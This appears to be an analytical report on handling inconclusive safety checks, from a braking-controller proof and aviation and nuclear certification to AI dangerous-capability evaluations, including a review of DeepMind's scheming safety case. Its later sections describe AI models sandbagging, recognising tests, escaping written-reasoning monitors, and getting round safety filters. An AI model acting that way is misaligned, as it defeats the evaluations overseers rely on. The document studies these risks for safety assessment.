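> "The property is that the network never commands less braking than formula F requires for the measured distance and closing speed. We divided the allowed inputs into 10,000 regions. Version 2.1 of the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic on the car's computer, satisfies the property throughout 9,700 of them, assuming that version 1.4 of the verifier has no bug affecting these proofs. These regions contain 97% of the inputs in last year's driving data. The verifier was inconclusive in the other 300,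 which Appendix B lists. A search from 1,000 starting points in each of the 300 found no violation. We then drew 3,000 inputs at random from these regions, in proportion to each region's share of that data, and the network satisfied the property on every one. If the mix of inputs stays the same, we are 95% confident that the network violates the property on at most one input in 33,000. The head of vehicle safety accepted this remaining doubt on 3 March and will review it if the network, the verifier or the mix of inputs changes."

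The statement gives an assessor enough information to disagree with it, which "verified safe" would not. One assessor might refuse to approve a car that could violate the property about once every nine hours of driving. Another might object that last year's data came from a few warm cities.

For a summary or a slide, the team could write "proved for 97% of expected inputs, tested but not proved for the other 3%". This wording leaves out the assumptions but doesn't mislead anyone about what the check achieved.

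### A card for each doubt

The full statement describes the result on one day, but the team also has to keep track of the doubt as the system changes. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 requirements for documenting a defeater, and grouped them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. Each card also has a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. A card for the braking controller might look like this:

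| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Residual |
| What | The check could not prove the braking property in 300 regions |
| Why | A violation there could make the car brake too late, and these regions receive 3% of inputs |
| Who | The verification team raised the doubt, and the head of vehicle safety accepted it |
| When | Review if the regions receive more than 5% of inputs in any month |
| Where | Version 2.1 of the braking network, in the regions that Appendix B lists |
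| How | The team ran 3,000 random tests, and cars now record how often they enter these regions |

The "when" field is the easiest to neglect and may be the most useful. If the unresolved regions received 5% of inputs instead of 3%, the bound would weaken from one violation in 33,000 inputs to one in 20,000, even if the mix of inputs inside those regions stayed the same. Writing down a trigger in advance means nobody has to decide whether a gradual change has become serious enough to mention.

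Filling in every field doesn't guarantee a good analysis. One worked card describes a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone can alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists evasive manoeuvres delayed by more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, which doesn't follow from those numbers. It also lists partial cloud as a trigger, but the remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can spot both problems quickly because the trigger, limit and remedy are on one page.

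Gohar and colleagues have published cards for several systems but have not yet tested with users whether the cards improve reviews. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills its file with minor, easily resolved doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

A signature on a card is worth little if the signer doesn't understand the doubt. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers write a statement arguing that they understand enough to decide. They would have to show that they can explain the case, reason about it, challenge it, revise it and predict what would happen if something changed. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

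For the braking controller, a good test would be to ask the head of vehicle safety what happens to the bound if 10% of inputs fall in the unresolved regions. Someone who answers that it rises to one violation in 10,000 understands the role of the operational profile. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a scenario about a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI risk. They designed tests of understanding but have not yet given them to decision-makers.

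### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six outside reviewers. They each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months.

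As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind's argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled. It cites other researchers for the need for situational awareness. The second part is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, since it did poorly on tests of both.

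The reviewers praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it, then listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. Many concern the wording of the main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". That claim covers far more than scheming, and it is stronger than the abstract, which says only "almost certainly incapable". The case does not define severe harm, nor does it say whether "internal deployment" means within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

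The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents that involved no concealment. They weaken DeepMind's premise but do not settle the matter, because a model that wanted to cause such an accident would still have to get a harmful change past the people reviewing its work. Knight Capital's loss is also below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers chose for severe harm.

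The reviewers' criticism of the tests is stronger. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness are variations on one task, in which the model must realise it needs to edit a configuration file. The tests mostly examine the model on its own, but in use, its instructions and stored memory might give it information it could not have worked out. The model might also have done badly on purpose to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

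DeepMind called the defeaters it named important but said the safety case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They wrote that if a safety case has unmitigated defeaters, "the residual risks cannot be accepted", but they also recommended leaving only defeaters whose risk somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted. Taken literally, the first statement would rule out all residual doubts, including the one about the 300 regions, so their position is best read as requiring the team to assess a doubt before anyone can accept it. DeepMind could meet that requirement without resolving all ten defeaters.

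Some of the other criticisms carry less weight. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Bloomfield helped create the method they applied, so departures from its format are not always flaws in the reasoning. The reviewers also built three counter-cases to DeepMind's argument, but they say these do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur. In the terms used for checks, they found the claim inconclusive rather than refuted.

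DeepMind argues that the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, while the reviewers recommend arguing that it lacks both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that DeepMind is wrong about each ability. If severe harm requires both abilities, the argument fails only if DeepMind is wrong about both, which has a 1% chance if the mistakes are independent. But sandbagging could defeat both sets of tests at once, which would push the chance towards 10%. If one ability is enough to cause severe harm, as the reviewers suspect, the argument fails if DeepMind is wrong about either, which has a 19% chance if the mistakes are independent. The probability of failure therefore depends more on whether severe harm requires both abilities than on small improvements to either set of tests.

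### Changing the argument after a failure

An "or" argument contains its own fallback, because the second reason can support the claim if the first fails. Teams often look for a fallback only after a check has failed, and people disagree about whether that is legitimate.

The new evidence may be perfectly good. Gohar and colleagues list adding an independent source of evidence as a way to mitigate a defeater. The 3,000 tests of the braking controller are such evidence, and running them after the inconclusive check does not make them weaker. But *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* names confirmation bias and "after-the-fact assurance" among the weaknesses of current practice. A team that has already built the system wants an argument that lets it go ahead, and with enough kinds of evidence to choose from, it will probably find one.

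Suppose a team has five independent fallback tests. A safe system passes each test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The system passes one test and fails the other four, but the safety case reports only the pass. A reader would think the result is 4.5 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. The full record is about 900 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, so leaving out the failures reverses the conclusion.

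The team should choose the fallback before seeing its result and report every line of evidence it tried. It matters less whether the team chose the fallback before the original check failed. Suppose the braking team decides after the inconclusive verdict to run 3,000 tests. If it writes down that number and what counts as a failure before running them, then reports all the results, it has no chance to pick a favourable outcome. A proof from a sound check doesn't need these precautions.

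The fallback also must not rely on whatever is in doubt. The braking tests don't rely on the verifier, so they can support the claim where the verifier failed. But the team judges each test with the same formula that defines the property. If the formula asks for too little braking on wet roads, the proofs and tests will all succeed and the car will still stop too late. To check the formula itself, the team needs something like braking trials on a wet track.

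Deciding in advance also means the team sets its target before it knows what it can achieve. If the braking team had required fewer than one violation in 100,000 inputs, it would be tempted to decide afterwards that one in 33,000 was good enough. The experts at the Sizewell B nuclear power station settled for a weaker figure than planned. Their change was defensible because engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, and that review could have shown that the weaker figure was not enough.

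## What certification rules ask for

A company that wants to fly an airliner or run a reactor has to convince a regulator, so it can't decide alone what a failed check means. Aviation authorities let developers replace some tests with proofs if the method is sound. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both analysis and testing, and even if both succeed, it limits how reliable a company may claim its software is. European aviation rules for neural networks are much less settled.

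### Aviation: a proof in place of a test

Companies that write software for airliners follow DO-178C, a standard that lists objectives for the developer to meet, such as showing that the code uses memory correctly. Developers have traditionally met these objectives with reviews, analyses and tests, and Miné and Delmas say this work accounts for more than half the cost of avionics software. The previous version of the standard mentioned formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving properties of software, but gave no guidance on them. DO-178C, which applies to new software from 2014, provides that guidance in a supplement called DO-333.

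The main condition in DO-333 is soundness, which the developer has to justify, so an unsound bug finder cannot qualify even if it raises hardly any false alarms. Completeness isn't a condition, so a sound analyser can qualify even if it raises thousands of them.

An inconclusive verdict therefore earns the developer no credit, but it isn't a fault either. The objective stays open and the developer can try another method. How well testing can replace the missing proof depends on the alarm. Suppose an analyser can't show that a table index stays in range. Eight tests cover every case if the index depends only on a switch with eight positions, but no practical number of tests will if it depends on several sensors and on everything that happened in the past hour.

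Developers can use proofs about source code to meet many objectives that they would otherwise meet by reading the code, such as limits on memory use and running time. They can also use proofs in place of some tests of the compiled program, including tests for overflow and for wrong responses to corrupted input. To replace these tests, they have to analyse the compiled program itself or show that compiling preserves the property they proved. DO-333 also requires them to describe and justify the assumptions behind a proof, such as the range of a sensor.

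Airbus has experimented with CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does. Miné and Delmas expect this to let Airbus run fewer tests with abnormal inputs and delete some defensive code where the analyser Astrée has proved that the errors it guards against can't happen. Deleting this code makes the program faster, but it also removes a check that would have caught an error if one of the proof's assumptions was wrong. The Ariane 5 engineers left three variables unprotected for a similar reason, although they relied on an argument worked out by hand.

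However much the developer proves about the code, engineers still have to test the program on the type of computer that the aircraft carries, because a proof about code can't show that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. When engineers test a program, they normally also measure which parts of it the tests run, since code that no test reaches may do something nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run any code, so the developer has to show in another way that the requirements are complete and that the program contains nothing unintended.

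In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce examples of such evidence. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system. They stress that the examples are not a complete certification effort.

The result of an unfinished analysis depends on the method. In theorem proving, engineers build a proof with a computer's help, and if they get stuck, they are left with a statement they couldn't prove. Model checking explores every state of a model of the system, and if it runs out of memory, it may produce nothing usable. Abstract interpretation, the over-approximating method behind Astrée, produces a list of alarms, each tied to a place in the code.

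A list of alarms is the easiest of these to divide between reviewers and testers, but dividing it can undermine the proofs. After some errors, Astrée assumes that the program stops, so the absence of later alarms is reliable only if the earlier alarms are false. A developer who tests three open alarms instead of proving them false leaves some later proofs in doubt. Airbus avoids this by working until no false alarms remain, which Souyris and Delmas consider necessary for safety and industrial reasons.

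### Nuclear: two legs

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case for a computer-based safety system to stand on two "legs". ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for its inspectors that is due for review in December 2026, describes them as follows:

- **Production excellence** means that the developer worked to accepted standards, managed quality well and tested every function.
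- **Independent confidence-building** means that a team independent of the suppliers examined the finished software, preferably with different methods.

In a nuclear safety case, the independent examination should be "searching" and reveal no significant faults. The operator gets credit for searching thoroughly and finding nothing serious, so an analysis can support the case even if it leaves some properties unproved. Under DO-333, by contrast, an aircraft developer gets credit for what the analysis proves.

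A search may find nothing because it is weak. ONR wants operators to demonstrate that a technique is adequate before they apply it. Operators also have to report the independent team's findings in the safety case and how they resolved them, so they shouldn't leave out unfavourable results.

The amount of evidence ONR expects depends on how reliable the operator claims the system is. Each class in the table also needs the analysis listed for the classes above it. The figure of 46,000 tests is ONR's, and the other two figures follow from the same formula.

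| Class of system | Lowest failure probability an operator may claim | Static analysis | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 100 | Design review | About 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | Control flow and data flow | About 4,600 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Boundary values, formal inspections, run-time errors | About 46,000 |

ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Even a million tests without a failure would not change this limit, which seems sensible because tests and proofs can both succeed when the requirement is wrong.

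The operator can make up for weaknesses in the developer's process with "compensating activities" aimed at them. A stronger leg can also reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. The operator can't count the same work twice, so if it uses static analysis to compensate for poor development records, the independent team should use something different, such as another tool. Even another tool may not be enough if the two share a faulty library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do.

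ONR is stricter when the independent team finds a significant number of real faults. If the team's methods catch half of a program's faults and the team finds ten, about ten more probably remain after those are corrected. ONR wants the operator to re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is safe.

An inconclusive alarm calls for a different response from a known fault. But ONR discourages code that is hard to analyse. It wants coding standards to steer programmers away from recursion, where a routine calls itself, and from requesting memory while the program runs, because both cause problems for static analysis. Developers therefore prevent some false alarms by accepting limits on how they write programs. ONR also warns that a tool may report only one example of each type of error and leave a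 more dangerous one unreported.

### Filling a gap with tests

EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, often buys devices that their manufacturers did not design for nuclear use. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF uses tests when the evidence about a manufacturer's process has gaps.

In one case, EDF needed a new controller for a valve that releases steam pressure, but could make only a limited assessment of how the manufacturer had developed the controller. Engineers tested the controller with random pressure changes generated by a model of the plant, and compared its responses with those of a model controller and of the controller it would replace. The tests exposed a configuration error, and after the engineers corrected it, every test passed.

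Another device had to raise an alarm if a strain reading changed by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. In tests, it missed some changes just beyond this limit because a feature not described in the manufacturer's documents rounded the time setting down to a multiple of 5 seconds. A reading that rises steadily by 63 units in 7 seconds rises by only 45 in 5 seconds, so the device gave no alarm. The engineers adjusted the settings and saw no failures in a new set of tests.

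Such tests don't always support a numerical claim. EDF also bought motor drives that the manufacturer had not developed to the usual safety standard. Engineers tested various starts and restarts they considered credible, without trying to match how often each would happen at the plant. The results supported installing the drives, but Kuball claims only qualitative confidence from the tests.

### The unfinished analysis at Sizewell B

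The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor was a much harder case, because the static analysis left some of its more complex code unexamined. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, calls the work retrospective, meaning that the engineers were analysing software that already existed. They had less opportunity to make the code easier to analyse than engineers following ONR's coding standards have now.

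The analysis also had to apply to the program the reactor would run. Ward cites a 1992 paper by Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric, the company building the station, on showing that the source code matched the contents of the memory chips. DO-333 raises the same problem about compiled code.

*Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported on an open letter from the British Computer Society to the nuclear inspectorate. The society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, which implied that errors might remain. It suggested upgrading the hard-wired second protection system. Roy White of Nuclear Electric replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

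White's reply is convincing only if the second system can make up for the software's faults. ONR gives the target for the two systems together as one failure in 10 million demands, typically by combining one in 1,000 for the computer-based system with one in 10,000 for the hard-wired one. If the unfinished analysis had supported only one in 100 for the software, the hard-wired system would have needed to reach one in 100,000.

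Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the systems don't tend to fail on the same demands. Nobody could confirm the combined figure by testing, since 99% confidence in one failure in 10 million would take about 46 million failure-free tests. The justification relied instead on the second system being simple hardware. ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can justify the same multiplication for two complex computer systems. When a safety function must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, ONR therefore normally expects the second system to be simple hardware, though it may accept two different computer systems as a special case.

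### Machine learning: guidance and proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing its approach to machine learning in a series of concept papers. Its first guidance covers systems that assist a human, and Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite it as advocating formal methods as a way to show compliance. The second edition, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also covers systems that work in a team with a human. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning systems, notes that the concept papers left several areas where researchers still had to find practical ways to comply.

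EASA and Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, tested formal methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their April 2023 report, says that formal methods can help assess whether a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The project also used statistical techniques. It did not recommend any particular tool, and it found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

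*ForMuLA* is therefore weak support for a rule that every property needs a proof. It is also a fairly undemanding test case, because maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground and the estimates don't control the aircraft. An estimate that is too long could still leave a worn bearing in service.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) covers properties such as monotonicity, which for a bearing could mean that more wear never increases the estimated remaining life. Existing tools can't efficiently prove such properties for every possible input, so the paper reduces the task to a representative set of cases. Even if all these proofs succeed, the safety case needs an argument that the cases are representative.

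ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Following it would not by itself get a system approved to fly, because an aircraft needs more than robustness.

EASA has started turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The second proposal also needs consultation, so the rules for those areas are unlikely to apply before 2027.

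The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a later target of 31 December 2026. Until regulators adopt such a standard, a developer with an inconclusive proof has to agree with them case by case on what else would be enough.

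### Can other evidence replace an inconclusive proof?

Under all these approaches, an inconclusive verdict counts as neither a fault nor a pass. Regulators also want evidence that the analysis covers the program in use. For the most critical nuclear systems, ONR expects engineers to work backwards from the machine code and compare the result with the specification. EASA's framework includes configuration control, which means tracking which version is in use.

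The bigger disagreement is over what can replace a missing proof. The check of the braking controller left 300 of 10,000 regions unproved. In those regions, 3,000 random tests found no violations, which supported a claim, with 95% confidence, that at most one input in 33,000 overall causes a violation.

An assessor applying the approach of DO-178C and DO-333 could give credit for the 9,700 proofs, but the figure of one in 33,000 would not make up for the missing proofs in the other 300 regions. The objectives concern whether the software meets its requirements, not how often it fails. The team would need a better proof, or tests that show the requirement is met throughout the 300 regions, which random sampling does not do.

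A nuclear inspector would be more willing to accept a probability, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts statistical testing only for systems that act on demand, such as a reactor shutdown system, and the braking controller runs continuously. If it were an emergency brake, the same tests would support a claim of about one failure in 22,000 demands at 99% confidence, but ONR would limit the claim to one in 10,000. To claim a lower failure rate, the manufacturer would need a second brake, which ONR would normally expect to be simple hardware.

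EASA's position is harder to predict. In a 2026 paper on its AI framework, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The manufacturer could perhaps exclude the 300 regions from that domain, if it can show that the car stays out of them or hands over control. *ForMuLA* uses statistics, which suggests that EASA might also accept tests inside those regions, but a bearing estimator is a poor precedent for a system that controls an aircraft.

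ONR's approach has the advantage of making the consequences of a missing proof explicit. The operator has to claim less for the software and find another system to make up the difference. This works for a reactor because simple switches can shut it down. But engineers often choose a neural network because no simple device can do the job, so there may be no simple backup for it.

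## When an AI developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability

There is often no simple backup or proof for a large language model. Nobody can yet verify that such a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, or that it cannot take over the work of the researchers who build it. Developers instead run inability evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. If the model does too well on them, the developer has to describe a danger it has neither demonstrated nor ruled out.

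### Ruling out a danger with easier tasks

Developers can rarely test for a dangerous capability directly. Asking novices to make a pathogen with a model's help would be unethical, and finding out whether a model can do a researcher's whole job could take months. So developers test models on easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do. A model that can't do these tasks presumably lacks the capability.

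Anthropic used this reasoning in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One danger it tracks is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, since AI might then advance faster than the methods for keeping it safe. Its tests include scaled-down research projects. Anthropic argues that a model that can't do most of these would fall short of what the company expects from a new researcher, so a score below 0.6 rules the ability out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and a score above the threshold calls for "closer scrutiny".

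Such a test resembles a sound but incomplete check that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A model passes this check by failing the tasks. If the developer has chosen the tasks well, every dangerous model scores high, so no dangerous model passes. But some harmless models score high too, so a high score is inconclusive.

| What the developer can claim | Verdict on "the model lacks the ability" | Evidence it needs |
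|---|---|---|
| Shown absent | Proved, if the test is sound | A low score on tasks that the ability requires |
| Not shown absent | Inconclusive | A high score on those tasks, and no demonstration of the danger |
| Shown present | Refuted | A demonstration of the dangerous ability |

A model can outscore human experts on biology questions without anyone having shown that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, on three sets of questions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 41%, 54% and 48% of them correctly, compared with 23%, 31% and 32% for human experts. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and OpenAI still had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

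The test becomes useless when nearly every new model scores high, which developers call saturation. The false alarm rate is then close to 100%, so a high score gives almost no reason for alarm and no reassurance.

### How a dangerous model can get a low score

Unlike a sound check, an inability evaluation can pass a dangerous model. The most common cause is weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the model to do its best. For example, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of code. The best result was 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. The same model therefore looked capable of a day's expert work with one scaffold and more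 than a week's with the other.

Too few attempts can have the same effect. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse and run programs, a small hacking exercise. The agent failed all 16 attempts in the first round, then succeeded in one of 30 when OpenAI retested it. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row.

Refusals can also hide an ability. The released version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer biology tasks, but a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of those tasks. Sometimes the product changes during the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent began answering some of SecureBio's questions after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search. It then scored lower than o3, an older model.

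Developers try to prevent such mistakes. Anthropic tests several versions of a model, including some without refusal training, and uses the highest score. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, but its conclusions don't always reflect this. For example, it writes that GPT-5 "did not meet our High thresholds" for AI self-improvement. GPT-5's scores were below the thresholds, but its actual ability could still meet them.

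Better elicitation may not help if the model underperforms on purpose. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert abilities. Reading a model's written reasoning is one defence. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, gave models clues that they could use only by reasoning in writing. The reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model was using a clue. A monitor could still miss a plan that needs no written reasoning.

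The model may even help prepare its own test. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. The company did not consider this a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

Even a modest rate of false passes matters if a developer treats a low score as proof that a model is harmless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that half of the 900 harmless ones score low. If the test is sound, none of the 450 low scorers is dangerous. If each dangerous model instead has a 20% chance of a low score, about 20 of them will also score low, and a low scorer has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous. Repeating the test may not lower that chance by much, since a model that hides an ability once will probably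 hide it again. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case raised the same possibility about its tests.

### Stricter safeguards as a precaution

When a test can't rule out a danger, a developer can act as if the danger were real. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it activated "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment about when models need more protection, required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them.

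The evidence came from comparing Opus 4 with earlier models. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the thresholds, so the tests did distinguish between models. But doing much better than the previous model doesn't establish that Opus 4 could give significant help with a weapon.

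Anthropic wanted the protections in place before they became necessary, and expected to improve them through use. It also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Its policy puts the burden of proof on the company. According to its announcement, the stricter safeguards apply to models that reach a threshold or that it has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

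Anthropic's claims were clear. It had not shown that the model lacked the dangerous capability at the ASL-3 threshold. For ASL-4, the next level, it said it had determined that the model did not need the protections, which is a stronger claim and needs stronger evidence. The label "released under the ASL-3 Standard" adds to this clarity because it describes the safeguards, not the model.

OpenAI's label is less clear. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the same paragraph, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence of this ability and was taking a precautionary approach. The full paragraph makes clear that OpenAI had not ruled out the danger, but someone who sees only "High capability" in a summary will think OpenAI had shown that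 the model has this ability.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities was mixed. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it beat 80% of individual experts but not the experts' consensus. It was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but worse than the median expert. SecureBio gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosecurity experts who each spent a few hours with the agent found that it could greatly speed up trained users. They thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

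OpenAI had a good reason to act anyway. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and it argued that several improvements that each look minor can together take a model past the threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it might never see an improvement large enough to trigger the safeguards.

In August OpenAI used almost the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5, although SecureBio had found the model broadly similar to o3. OpenAI had become less willing to assume that a borderline model lacked the capability, so the label doesn't imply that GPT-5 was much more capable than o3.

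Precaution also changes the safety case's claim from "the model can't help with this" to "the safeguards will stop it from helping", which needs its own evidence. Anthropic paid outside researchers to attack the filters on Opus 4, and they found a few ways around them that might work, which the company then addressed. Problems can also go unnoticed. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. Even filters that work well will block some harmless requests.

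### A survey in place of saturated tests

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out much about what Opus 4.6 could do. The table shows the model's results on tasks the company had used as early signs that a model could automate AI research. When a model reaches the threshold on a test, that test can no longer rule out this ability.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Reached? |
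|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with the experimental scaffold | Yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | Yes |
| Improve a weaker model's results on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 22 | Yes |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | No |
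| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 66% | No |

A miss on a test rules out the dangerous capability only if nobody could do an entry-level researcher's job without the skill it tests. Many good researchers would struggle to write the compiler, so a miss on that test does not rule the capability out. Anthropic sensibly did not rely on the two misses, even though on the strictest reading they would have been enough. It concluded that the tests were saturated or nearly so, and decided to stop using them.

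Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its headline result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

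Anthropic had a reason to ask the five again, because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it didn't contact the other eleven, so it would have missed anyone who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

Anthropic repeated the inference from this survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the selective follow-up a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also considered the small sample a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had sincerely answered "unlikely", up to 17% of the technical staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

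METR was more worried about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so every respondent could have thought the chance was 40% and still been counted as a "no". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. Based on its own experiments with software developers, it also doubted that staff could accurately estimate how AI affects their work. The survey's wording may also have influenced their answers, since a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

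Even a perfect survey would have missed part of the danger. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing researchers. If models ran and analysed all the experiments while humans only chose the direction, respondents would still answer "no".

Anthropic also counted one of the five as a "no", although this person never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the error. An accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

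METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important scientific field. On the report's evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. The outside evidence came after the release, so it supports the claim about risk but not the decision Anthropic made in February.

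In Anthropic's defence, the company published the original split of answers and said its case for ruling out the ability was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It had also found real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. This is better evidence than the survey, because a model that fails ordinary parts of a job cannot fully automate it, at least with its current tools. Anthropic also prepared a sabotage risk report to the standard required for a model that had crossed the threshold, so the decision did not depend on the survey alone.

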